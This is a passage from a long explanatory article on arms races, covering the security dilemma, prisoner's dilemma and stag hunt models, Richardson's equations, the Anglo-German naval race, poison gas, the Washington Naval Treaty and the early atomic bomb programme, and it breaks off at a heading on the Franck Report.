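# Arms races, autonomous weapons and whether competition drives destructive technology out of control

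## What an arms race is, and the claim about runaway destructiveness

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up or improve weapons mainly in response to each other. Writers have used the phrase since the 1850s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Race*, but it was only after the First World War that politicians and the public came to believe such races had their own momentum, strong enough to make war inevitable. The phrase often comes with a broader claim that competition between states or firms pushes them to build ever more destructive technology, and that well-intentioned people inside the race cannot stop it. The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave a short version of this claim in *Arms Races* (1958), writing that in an arms race "what is technically possible tends to become politically necessary."

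The claim bundles four propositions, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

1. Competition speeds up development. This would look weak if weapons arrived at about the same pace with and without a serious rival, or if spending followed domestic causes. The United States enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s, for instance, and Huntington could connect the expansion to no other power's actions.
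2. Competition favours more destructive technology. Races that went mainly into defences would count against this, and so would weapons that states dropped while their rivals still had them.
3. No participant can stop alone. One clear case of a state that halted first and ended up no less safe would show that this is not a law. A run of such cases would sink it.
4. Good intentions do not change the outcome. This is the hardest to test, because it takes a judgement about what would have happened if particular people had not objected, resigned or negotiated. The best evidence against it would be a treaty or a cancelled programme that those people brought about and that their governments had not already wanted.

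Even if neither of two countries can safely stop alone, good intentions are not necessarily useless, because scientists, officials and voters may still get both to stop together.

### Telling a race from ordinary rearmament

States buy weapons all the time, and only some of that buying counts as an arms race. Huntington limited the term to a progressive, competitive, peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, wanted a measurable criterion and chose simultaneous abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations, driven by the military rivalry itself rather than by domestic forces. The nations also had to be roughly equal in strength and have closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. According to Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021),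 Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation normal, while growth in arms races was above 10% and sometimes as high as 20 to 25%.

Wallace built an index by multiplying the two sides' smoothed growth rates, so the score is high only when both accelerate together. Two states growing at 12% each would score 144, while a pair at 24% and 2% would score 48. Of the 99 disputes he examined, 28 followed an arms race, and 23 of those became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Other researchers soon argued that both the index and the choice of disputes were flawed, as Sample (1997) recounts in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*. Governments may also arm because they expect a war, in which case the arming may not be what causes it. Finally, the finding is only about war, and a race that ends peacefully can still leave both sides with far more destructive arsenals than they started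 with.

Many arms races have ended peacefully. Huntington listed thirteen between 1840 and his own day. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editor sorted them by outcome. Of the twelve that were over, five had ended in war, three had ended in arms control and four had petered out. The sorting is somewhat generous, because it counts the Anglo-German naval race as having petered out in 1912, two years before the two countries went to war.

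Huntington's more useful distinction is between a quantitative race, to own more weapons, and a qualitative race, to invent better ones. He compared the quantitative kind to a marathon, which the side with more resources and determination tends to win. A qualitative race is more like a series of sprints, each from a fresh starting line, because every new weapon devalues the stock of old ones. With rapid innovation, he wrote, arms races are "always beginning, never ending". He thought these fresh starts pushed rivals towards equality and made war less likely. That offers little reassurance about destructiveness, since the races he considered safest also keep producing new weapons.

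A spending test can miss a qualitative arms race. British naval spending fell from about £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, so it would not have met Wallace's threshold. Yet during this period Britain introduced the Dreadnought, the battleship that made every earlier one obsolete.

Scharre used Wallace's criterion to deny that there was an arms race in military AI, citing an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget. Those figures are well out of date. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes a total request of $1.5 trillion, 42% above the current year. A Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) said it includes the largest investment in drone and counter-drone technology in American history. Funding for the Defense Autonomous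 Warfare Group would rise from $225.9 million to nearly $54 billion, though an official quoted by Task & Purpose said this sum gathers the department's unmanned programmes under one heading, so not all of the increase is new money.

Growth of 42% is far above Wallace's threshold, but it is only a request to Congress, and it covers one country. His test also requires a comparable surge on the other side, with rivalry as the cause. A drone budget is also not the same as a budget for autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, while many drones have a human pilot who does both.

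### The security dilemma

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard explanation of why states that want only to be left alone arm against each other, and named the problem the security dilemma. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack. When one acquires power to protect itself, its neighbours feel less secure, prepare for the worst and arm in turn, even if none of them is aggressive.

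Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when the dilemma is severe and when it hardly matters. He identified two conditions that make it worse: attack has the advantage over defence, and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, so that a peaceful state and an aggressor buy the same weapons.

The balance between attack and defence settles whether a race runs away in the literal sense. Jervis put the question in dollars: does a state need more or less than one dollar of defence to offset a dollar that its rival spends on attack? Suppose it needs fifty cents, and that each side answers every increase at that rate. An extra $100 million on one side draws $50 million from the other, then $25 million, then $12.5 million, and the whole exchange levels off at $200 million. If each dollar takes a dollar or more to offset, the sum has no limit. (Lewis Fry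 Richardson's equations, from the years between the world wars, treat the same process more fully.)

Jervis combined his two conditions into four possible worlds. If attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look like defensive ones, arms races are likely and a crisis can easily become a war. If defence has the advantage but the weapons still look alike, the security dilemma is milder, and Jervis thought most of history resembled this. If the weapons can be told apart but attack has the advantage, peaceful states can buy defences and get some warning of an aggressor. The safest world is one where the weapons can be told apart and defence has the advantage.

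Missiles illustrate the difference. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. Land-based missiles can be used for either, so each side has to watch how many the other has. Jervis argued that missiles on submarines are ill-suited to destroying other submarines. If both sides relied on them and cared only about being able to retaliate, each could build as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond.

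Beliefs about technology can matter as much as the technology. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous of his worlds because its leaders expected the attacker to win quickly. But when war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. He concluded that governments would have been living in the safest world if they had understood the weapons they already owned.

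Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, disputes that conditions vary this much. He rejects the account based on attack and defence, and finds that great powers always face the dilemma and almost invariably compete because of it. If he is right, the claim about runaway technology is better supported than Jervis would allow, but it still needs a further argument that competing for security leads to building ever more destructive technology.

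### Two games and what hangs on the choice

The claim that no one can stop alone usually rests on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither competes than if both do. For example, two states, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon. Each state scores the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and A's score is listed first.

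| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. So A builds in either case, B reasons the same way, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back. Trust doesn't solve this, because A would still gain a point by building even if it were certain that B would hold back.

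If the top two scores are swapped, so that each state prefers a world without the weapon to being its only owner, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

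Restraint is now the best response to restraint, so if both states hold back, neither gains by building. Building is still the best response to building, however, and fear can lead both to build. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B's restraint. A's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from building, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If the payoff from being caught unarmed rises from 1 to 1.5, the required probability drops to one third. This illustrates Jervis's point about vulnerability, that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does.

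Governments can also change the numbers through arms control, which means agreed limits on building, testing, owning or using weapons. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* gives it three aims, which are to make war less likely, less destructive when it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Verification is how the parties check that others keep an agreement. Good verification raises *p* and also reduces the gain from cheating by exposing it early.

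Repetition has a similar effect even with the scores of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side restrains itself until the other builds, and then builds in every later round. A side that builds first gains one point in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always *d*, the expected later loss is *d*/(1 − *d*), which outweighs the gain once *d* exceeds one half. This reasoning fails if a side believes that a weapon would settle the contest for good, because it then expects no later rounds in which to lose points. Huntington thought the fear of such a breakthrough had almost no basis in recent experience, and pointed out that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, itself a rarity, had lasted four years.

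The scores given to the outcomes therefore settle much of the argument in advance. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, considered a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. It compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and it favoured building. Jervis noticed that it left out the case in which neither built. The memorandum therefore did not show that mutual restraint would be unstable.

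The scores also depend on what the rival wants. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard prescription for greedy states is deterrence, but a build-up may only frighten an insecure state further. A government that mistakes an insecure rival for a greedy one can therefore cause the arms race it expected.

### Measuring destructiveness

Destructiveness is how much harm a technology can do, and no single number measures it. The obvious measure is explosive power. A one-megaton bomb has the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT, or a billion kilograms, so matching it would take 500 million small drones carrying two kilograms of explosive each. But drones are cheap enough for small states and armed groups to buy, while only a handful of governments have ever built a hydrogen bomb. From the hydrogen bomb to the small drone, the power of each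 weapon has fallen enormously, but so has its cost, and the number of users has grown.

A more accurate missile can destroy a hardened silo with a smaller warhead, so an arsenal's explosive power may fall even as the temptation to strike first grows.

Scharre's main worry about military AI is that each side will automate more of its operations to keep pace with the other, until battle moves faster than people can make decisions and leaders can no longer limit or end it. This could happen without weapons becoming more destructive. He compares it to financial markets, where trading in milliseconds has contributed to sudden crashes. A regulator can halt trading, however, and no one has that power over armies.

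A weapon can also be harmful without being militarily useful. Scharre notes that fear of French work on poison gas helped drive Germany's own programme in the First World War, and that gas added to the suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage. Anyone who claims that competition favours more destructive technology therefore has to specify the measure they are using, because the same weapon can support the claim on one measure and weaken it on another.

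## Battleships, poison gas and Richardson's equations, 1860–1939

Some inventors of the industrial age expected deadlier weapons to reduce the killing in war. Richard Gatling, who patented a hand-cranked machine gun in 1862, had watched troops leave Indianapolis for the American Civil War and the wounded, sick and dead return. Disease had caused most of the deaths. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* (2026) quotes an 1877 letter in which he recalled his idea that a gun could "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred", so that governments would need smaller armies and expose fewer men to battle and disease.

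Governments kept their armies and added Gatling guns. If they had wanted a fixed amount of firepower, they would have needed fewer soldiers. Gatling would sell to anyone, and his company's crews sometimes demonstrated the gun by firing on a prospective customer's enemies. In 1879 one British Gatling gun shot down 473 Zulus in a few minutes. By the First World War every major army had machine guns, and the combatants mobilised more than 60 million men.

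By contrast, Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner in 1892, "My factories may put an end to war sooner than your congresses," in the version given in Peter Nobel's *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (2001). He thought civilised nations would recoil and dismiss their troops once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. He also wanted states to act jointly against any country that broke the peace. No weapon of 1914 could do what he described, so the First World War does not strictly refute him, but governments went a long way towards that level of destructive power without recoiling.

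### The dreadnought race

The best-known race of the period began with the German Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900. They set out a massive expansion directed against Britain, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain would not risk fighting it, even if it did not match the Royal Navy.

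In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which had ten 12-inch guns and a top speed of 21.6 knots, according to the History Learning Site. Earlier battleships usually carried four guns of that size. The new ship devalued Britain's large stock of older battleships along with everyone else's, which left Germany with a smaller gap to close. But Seligmann points out in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that many of the slips on which German yards had built battleships could not launch a ship of the new size.

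Britain's Liberal government then tried some restraint, trimming its building programme and ordering only two dreadnoughts in 1908. Germany responded by amending its naval law that year to start four large ships annually. This is some of the better evidence for the claim that no participant can stop alone, though Britain had only slowed down and remained well ahead.

The scare of 1909 followed when reports reached London that German yards were collecting material for ships they were not due to begin until April 1909. British planners had assumed that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers by the spring of 1912, against 18 for Britain. The Admiralty now raised its estimate to 17 German ships, and thought 21 possible. Crowds and newspapers demanded that Britain build eight new ships at once, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." Winston Churchill, who opposed the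 increase, later joked that the Admiralty had wanted six, the economists had offered four, and the cabinet had compromised on eight.

In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten.

The reports had a basis in fact, however. Tirpitz admitted to the German parliament in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts months early, one to the Schichau yard in Danzig and one to Blohm und Voss in Hamburg. He said he had done it to get a better price. Seligmann shows that the Admiralty's error was to infer that ships begun early would be finished early. British officers who had toured the German yards and the Krupp gun works had seen excellent facilities, but not the slow procurement rules or the late deliveries of armour plate that kept construction times at 36 to 40 months. The director of naval intelligence thought Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year, while another Admiralty estimate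 put Britain's own maximum at six.

The politics of this decision bear on the claim that good intentions make no difference. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had long opposed defence spending, and the prime minister had appointed him largely to resist the admirals. The intelligence changed his mind so thoroughly that he threatened to resign unless he got the ships. David Lloyd George and Churchill argued against him in cabinet and lost. Competition overrode a preference for restraint in this case, but through a mistake about what the rival could build.

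### Mulliner and the arms firms

A popular account blames the scare on an arms salesman, H. H. Mulliner, the managing director of the Coventry Ordnance Works. In May 1906 he told the British government that Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity to make heavy guns. He had an obvious interest in British orders. Hansard's *HC Deb 14 July 1909 vol 7 c2018* (1909) records an MP still asking McKenna to find orders for the company because its plant stood idle. That August Mulliner, angry at his treatment, revealed his part in a letter to The Times. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a page on the arms trade campaign site Arming All Sides, says his warnings stimulated massive naval spending and were entirely false.

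The Admiralty's files support a weaker charge. An officer wrote on Mulliner's 1906 letter that confirmation from "an unprejudiced source" was desirable. Mulliner's claim about Krupp's growth was true, and the navy had known of the expansion since 1905. When he wrote again in July 1908, the director of naval intelligence commented that Mulliner only confirmed existing reports.

The stronger case for the influence of arms firms involves Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who had become a senior manager at Vickers, which made warships and guns and was much larger than Mulliner's firm. The Admiralty turned to him to corroborate the naval attaché's reports. Dawson travelled to Danzig in February 1909, was refused entry to the Schichau works, and walked out onto the ice to look at the slips. He also supplied figures on Krupp's nickel purchases and reports from an informant in Germany. Seligmann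 presumes that the navy trusted Dawson because of his naval background. But Vickers, like Mulliner's firm, stood to gain from a bigger programme, so the government was checking its evidence for buying battleships with a company that built them. Nothing suggests that Dawson lied, and the attaché's reports had raised the alarm before his arrived.

### How the naval race ended

In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to explore a deal. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. Britain wanted a smaller German naval programme and would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. 1914-1918-Online concludes that the talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept an agreement to its own disadvantage. The simple game in which two states choose whether to build leaves out this difference in what the governments wanted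 from a deal.

By then Germany was losing the naval race anyway. Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, against Germany's 26. Britain could raise the money through taxes, though Lloyd George's 1909 budget caused a constitutional crisis, while German governments struggled to find new revenue. Between 1908 and 1913 naval spending rose by 44% in Britain and 37% in Germany, according to MiGFlug, a commercial aviation blog, and the German army's budget grew faster than the navy's. New army laws in 1912 and 1913 added well over 100,000 men to Germany's peacetime strength.

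Britain outspent Germany, and the naval race slowed without a treaty. That counts against the idea that such races accelerate without limit, but the rivalry had not ended. Germany shifted its spending to the arms race on land with France and Russia, where it feared that Russian rearmament would soon leave it outmatched. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (2014), German fear of Russian arms and British fear of the German navy both contributed heavily to the outbreak and spread of the war.

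### Poison gas from the Hague ban to 1945

At the Hague conference of 1899, before any government had a gas shell worth using, most of the European powers promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise applied only in wars between states that had made it. The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan refused to join. He argued that nobody had yet developed such a shell, and said he could not see why gassing men was crueller than sinking a warship at night and drowning its crew.

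On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released about 150 tons of chlorine from nearly 6,000 cylinders, and it drifted over the Allied trenches. The Hague Declaration of 1899 had banned projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas, but German officials could say that a cylinder is not a projectile. Britain used chlorine at Loos five months later. Both sides then adopted phosgene, which is deadlier, and in 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin and so injured even soldiers wearing masks.

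The chemist Fritz Haber directed the German programme. His colleague Otto Hahn later recalled objecting that gas would violate the Hague agreement. Haber answered that the French had already begun using gas-filled rifle ammunition, and that gas would save countless lives if it ended the war sooner. Hahn joined the programme. The second argument is close to Gatling's, and it failed for a similar reason. The enemy got masks and gas of its own. By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly 1% of the war's military dead.

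The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons, but not making or storing them. Decades later, the Chemical Weapons Convention banned making and storing chemical weapons. Many governments joined the protocol while reserving the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice it was a promise not to use gas first. The United States and Japan signed it but did not ratify it until the 1970s.

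The Geneva Protocol did not protect countries that could not retaliate. Italy had ratified it and still used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan used gas in China from 1937. Between 1939 and 1945, however, the main armies in Europe hardly used gas in battle, although they held large stocks.

Germany even had tabun, the first nerve agent, which its enemies lacked. German chemists had discovered it in 1936, and the country went on to make about 12,000 tons of it. When Hitler asked about using it in 1943, Otto Ambros, a chemist and industrialist, wrongly told him that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. An inflated estimate of a rival's strength had led Britain to build more battleships in 1909, but this one encouraged restraint by raising the fear of retaliation.

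Other causes played a part. Gas was awkward to use in a fast-moving campaign, and many officers disliked it. In July 1944 Churchill asked his staff to study using gas against Germany, and they advised him not to. Moral scruples cannot explain Germany's decision not to use gas in battle, since the same regime murdered well over two million people, most of them Jews, with gas in its camps and vans.

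Competition therefore produced deadlier chemicals, as the broader claim predicts, and no treaty stopped their development. But competition did not force either side to use them. The ban was a qualified success for arms control, because it held best between enemies who could retaliate with gas.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the war Britain, the United States and Japan were all planning new battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by offering to scrap 30 American ships, built or building, if the others made comparable cuts, and he named the ships. The treaty that five powers signed in February 1922 stopped most battleship construction for ten years and set these limits:

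| | Ratio | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 1.67 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 1.67 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty limited the quality of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) as well as their numbers. No new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

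Several things made agreement easier than in 1912. The navy took about a third of the Japanese government's budget, and the American Congress did not want to pay for the ships already on order. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so each party could roughly verify what the others were doing without inspectors. Japan wanted a limit of 70% of American tonnage, but American codebreakers had read its telegrams and knew it would settle for 60%. In exchange for Japan accepting the lower figure, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

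One weakness of the treaty was that it capped the size of individual cruisers at 10,000 tons but not their number. The navies promptly built cruisers up to that size, and the London treaty of 1930 had to limit those as well. Some governments understated the weight of their ships. The treaty also let the powers convert unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, which both launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor in 1941.

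Politics weakened the treaty more than its loopholes did. Many Japanese officers regarded the lower ratio as a humiliation, and after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 the government grew less interested in limits. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The following year Japan laid down the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had permitted.

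Rivals scrapped large numbers of ships and, for about fourteen years, stopped competing in the most expensive weapon of their time. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people inside a race can never stop it. But some of the competition moved to other weapons, and the carrier turned out to be more powerful than the battleship it replaced.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist, a pioneer of weather forecasting and a Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. He wanted to know how an arms race could run away without anyone intending it. His model has two equations:

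dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the armament levels of two nations, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The other terms, as Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* sets them out, are these:

- k and l are the defence coefficients, which measure how strongly each nation reacts to the other's arms.
- a and b measure the fatigue and expense of keeping up one's own arms, which slow further growth.
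- g and h are grievances that do not depend on the other side's arms. A negative value means contentment.

If g and h are positive, disarmament does not last. When x and y are both zero, the equations become dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h, so both sides start arming again.

The levels stop changing when both rates are zero. Solving the two equations then gives a balance point:

x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

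y₀ = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

To see whether the nations return to this point after a disturbance, let X and Y be their distances from it. The grievances drop out, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Try a solution in which both distances change in proportion to e^(λt), so that a negative λ means they shrink and a positive λ means they grow. Substituting gives (λ + a)(λ + b) = kl, or

λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0.

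Both roots are real. Their sum, −(a + b), is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, the product is positive, so the roots have the same sign and must both be negative. Every disturbance then dies away. If ab is less than kl, one root is positive and the gap grows exponentially. Stability therefore requires ab > kl, which means that restraint from cost has to outweigh the two sides' reactions to each other.

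Take two identical nations with a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 10. If k = l = 0.3, then ab is 0.25 and kl is 0.09, and the race settles at 10/(0.5 − 0.3) = 50 each. Double the reactions to k = l = 0.6 and kl becomes 0.36, which exceeds 0.25. Starting from no arms at all, each side then follows these paths:

| Years | k = l = 0.3 | k = l = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 65 |
| 10 | 43 | 172 |
| 20 | 49 | 639 |

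This is another form of Jervis's question about dollars of attack and defence. For each unit of its rival's arms, a state eventually adds k/a units of its own, which is 0.6 in the stable case and 1.2 in the unstable one.

Contentment does not always prevent an arms race. If k and l stay at 0.6 but both grievances are −10, so that neither side has any quarrel with the other, the balance point is now 100 each. Two nations that start at 90 will disarm, while two that start at 110 will keep arming. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemned as aggressive intention was only defensiveness.

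Whether Richardson's model produces a runaway arms race depends on what each nation reacts to. He also tried a version in which each nation responds to the gap between the two arsenals rather than to the size of the other's arsenal. That version is always stable, so states that seek only to keep level would not escalate without limit. He judged it inadequate as a description because arms races do occur.

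### How well the model fits 1909–13

Richardson tested his equations on the defence budgets of two alliances before the First World War, in millions of pounds:

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |

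Richardson assumed that the two alliances reacted equally (k = l) and tired equally (a = b). Adding the equations then predicts that the yearly increase in total spending rises linearly with the total. The five totals give four increases, which lie very close to a line with a slope of 0.73 per year. This slope equals k − a, and its positive value implies an unstable race. The line reaches zero growth at about £194 million, which Richardson interpreted as the amount of arms spending that goodwill between the alliances could have offset. Actual spending in 1909 was £199 million.

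By then Richardson had changed the meaning of x. His 1938 letter to Nature, *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, defined it as threats minus co-operation, with arms counted as threats and trade, travel and correspondence between the alliances counted as co-operation.

Richardson was surprised by how well the line fitted. He placed the foreign politics of the time between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man", in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016).

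The fit is weaker evidence than it seems. A line has two free parameters, so four points barely test it. The slope also gives only the difference between k and a, so the graph could have looked the same if neither alliance had reacted to the other and each had been growing under its own momentum. Smith (2020) makes the general point in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that exponential growth can come from interest groups inside each country, or from both countries responding to a third.

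The separate budgets look less regular than the total. German and Austrian spending rose by less than £10 million between 1909 and 1912, while French and Russian spending rose by almost £30 million. Then Germany's army law produced a sudden jump in 1913. The data exclude Britain, so they don't cover the naval race. The trend also could not have lasted, because by 1918 it would have taken the four countries' combined spending to about £3.8 billion, thirteen times the 1913 figure.

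Later researchers had more data, but Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. Such equations had seemed to fit India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter similarly criticized spiral theories of the nuclear arms race, arguing that actual spending did not follow the path they predicted.

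The model is more useful as an explanation of how a race could run away than as a forecast. Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They include nothing to represent a deliberate agreement such as the treaty negotiated at Washington.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson expected an unstable race to end in war, but he found that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Most wars therefore seem to have had other causes, though historians may have missed some races because they rarely looked at the figures.

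Statistical studies since then have mostly tested a narrower claim, that a prior arms race makes a military dispute between two states more likely to lead to war. Wallace reported very strong support for this claim in 1979. Critics objected that he had split the two world wars into many separate pairs of countries. Germany's disputes with France, Russia and Britain in 1914 were not independent events, yet each pair could count as another confirmation. Critics also found his smoothed growth index hard to reproduce.

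In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, Paul Diehl (1983) merged such related disputes and used a simpler test for a mutual build-up. Both sides had to have increased military spending by an average of at least 8% a year over the three years before the dispute. Of the 12 disputes between major powers that met this test, 3 (25%) became wars, compared with 10 (14%) of the 74 that did not meet it. With so few cases, the difference could easily have arisen by chance. Ten of the 13 wars did not follow a mutual build-up. Changing the coding rules had removed nearly all of Wallace's result.

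Susan Sample re-examined both studies in 1997 and reached a conclusion between the two. She found that mutual build-ups did make escalation more likely, but the pattern was much weaker after 1945. A plausible reason is that nuclear weapons made leaders more careful, although the Cold War also differed from earlier periods in other ways.

All of these studies began with disputes, so they missed arms races between states that never had a dispute. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this in 2005 by first listing arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993 and then looking for conflict. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. But states with a long history of hostility are also the most likely to race and to fight. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl examined that problem in 2011, and researchers still disagree about whether arms races cause wars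 or are a symptom of rivalry.

On balance, the evidence supports a moderate link between arms races and war before 1945, far weaker than the one Wallace reported. Richardson thought the danger lay in acceleration, with each year's increase larger than the last, but later researchers have generally measured only how fast spending was growing.

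## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1955

In December 1938 Otto Hahn, the chemist who had set aside his objections to poison gas in 1915, split the uranium nucleus in Berlin with his colleague Fritz Strassmann. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, saw that this might make possible a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. He had thought of the idea in 1933 and kept it secret. Early in 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing their neutron measurements so that German scientists could not use them, but a group in Paris published anyway.

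Szilard then turned to the American government. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped draft. It warned that one bomb of a new type, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Roosevelt set up a committee, which got $6,000 for its first year. He approved a serious programme only in October 1941, after a British committee concluded that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war.

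Many of those who joined did so reluctantly. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He wrote that he never meant the Allies to use it, even against Germany (quoted in Miller, 2005, *leaving manhatten project*).

### The German programme and the scientists who stayed

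In June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. That was too late to matter in the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. *Are you really in a race?* adds that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, could not rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Germany kept a small research effort going. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project that August, so the United States did nearly all of its work on the bomb after its supposed rival had dropped out.

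The Allies did not know this. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany was doing any large-scale work, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found that proof in Strasbourg late that year.

The Bulletin article concludes that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given what they knew. That seems fair, but it does not cover 1945, when the Allies knew there was no German bomb and work continued at full speed. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the mistaken belief in a race with Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. This is a guess, and it overstates the influence of Einstein's letter and understates that of the British findings of 1941.

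Rotblat had his first shock in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. At the time, thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he still stayed because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut to a bomb. Once he learned they had given up trying to build one, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

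*Rotblat Account* gives the reasons Rotblat heard from colleagues who stayed on the project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and wanted to put off any argument about it until peace came. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority and that most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

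Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. This is hard to verify, because security officers kept his reason from everyone at Los Alamos. They had a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He showed that this was fabricated, but they still insisted that he keep quiet, and he agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Anyone else who left for the same reason might have had to hide it too. The count also omits people who refused to join, such as the physicist Lise Meitner. Because Rotblat could not say why he left, his departure gave his colleagues no occasion to reconsider their own position.

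### The Franck Report

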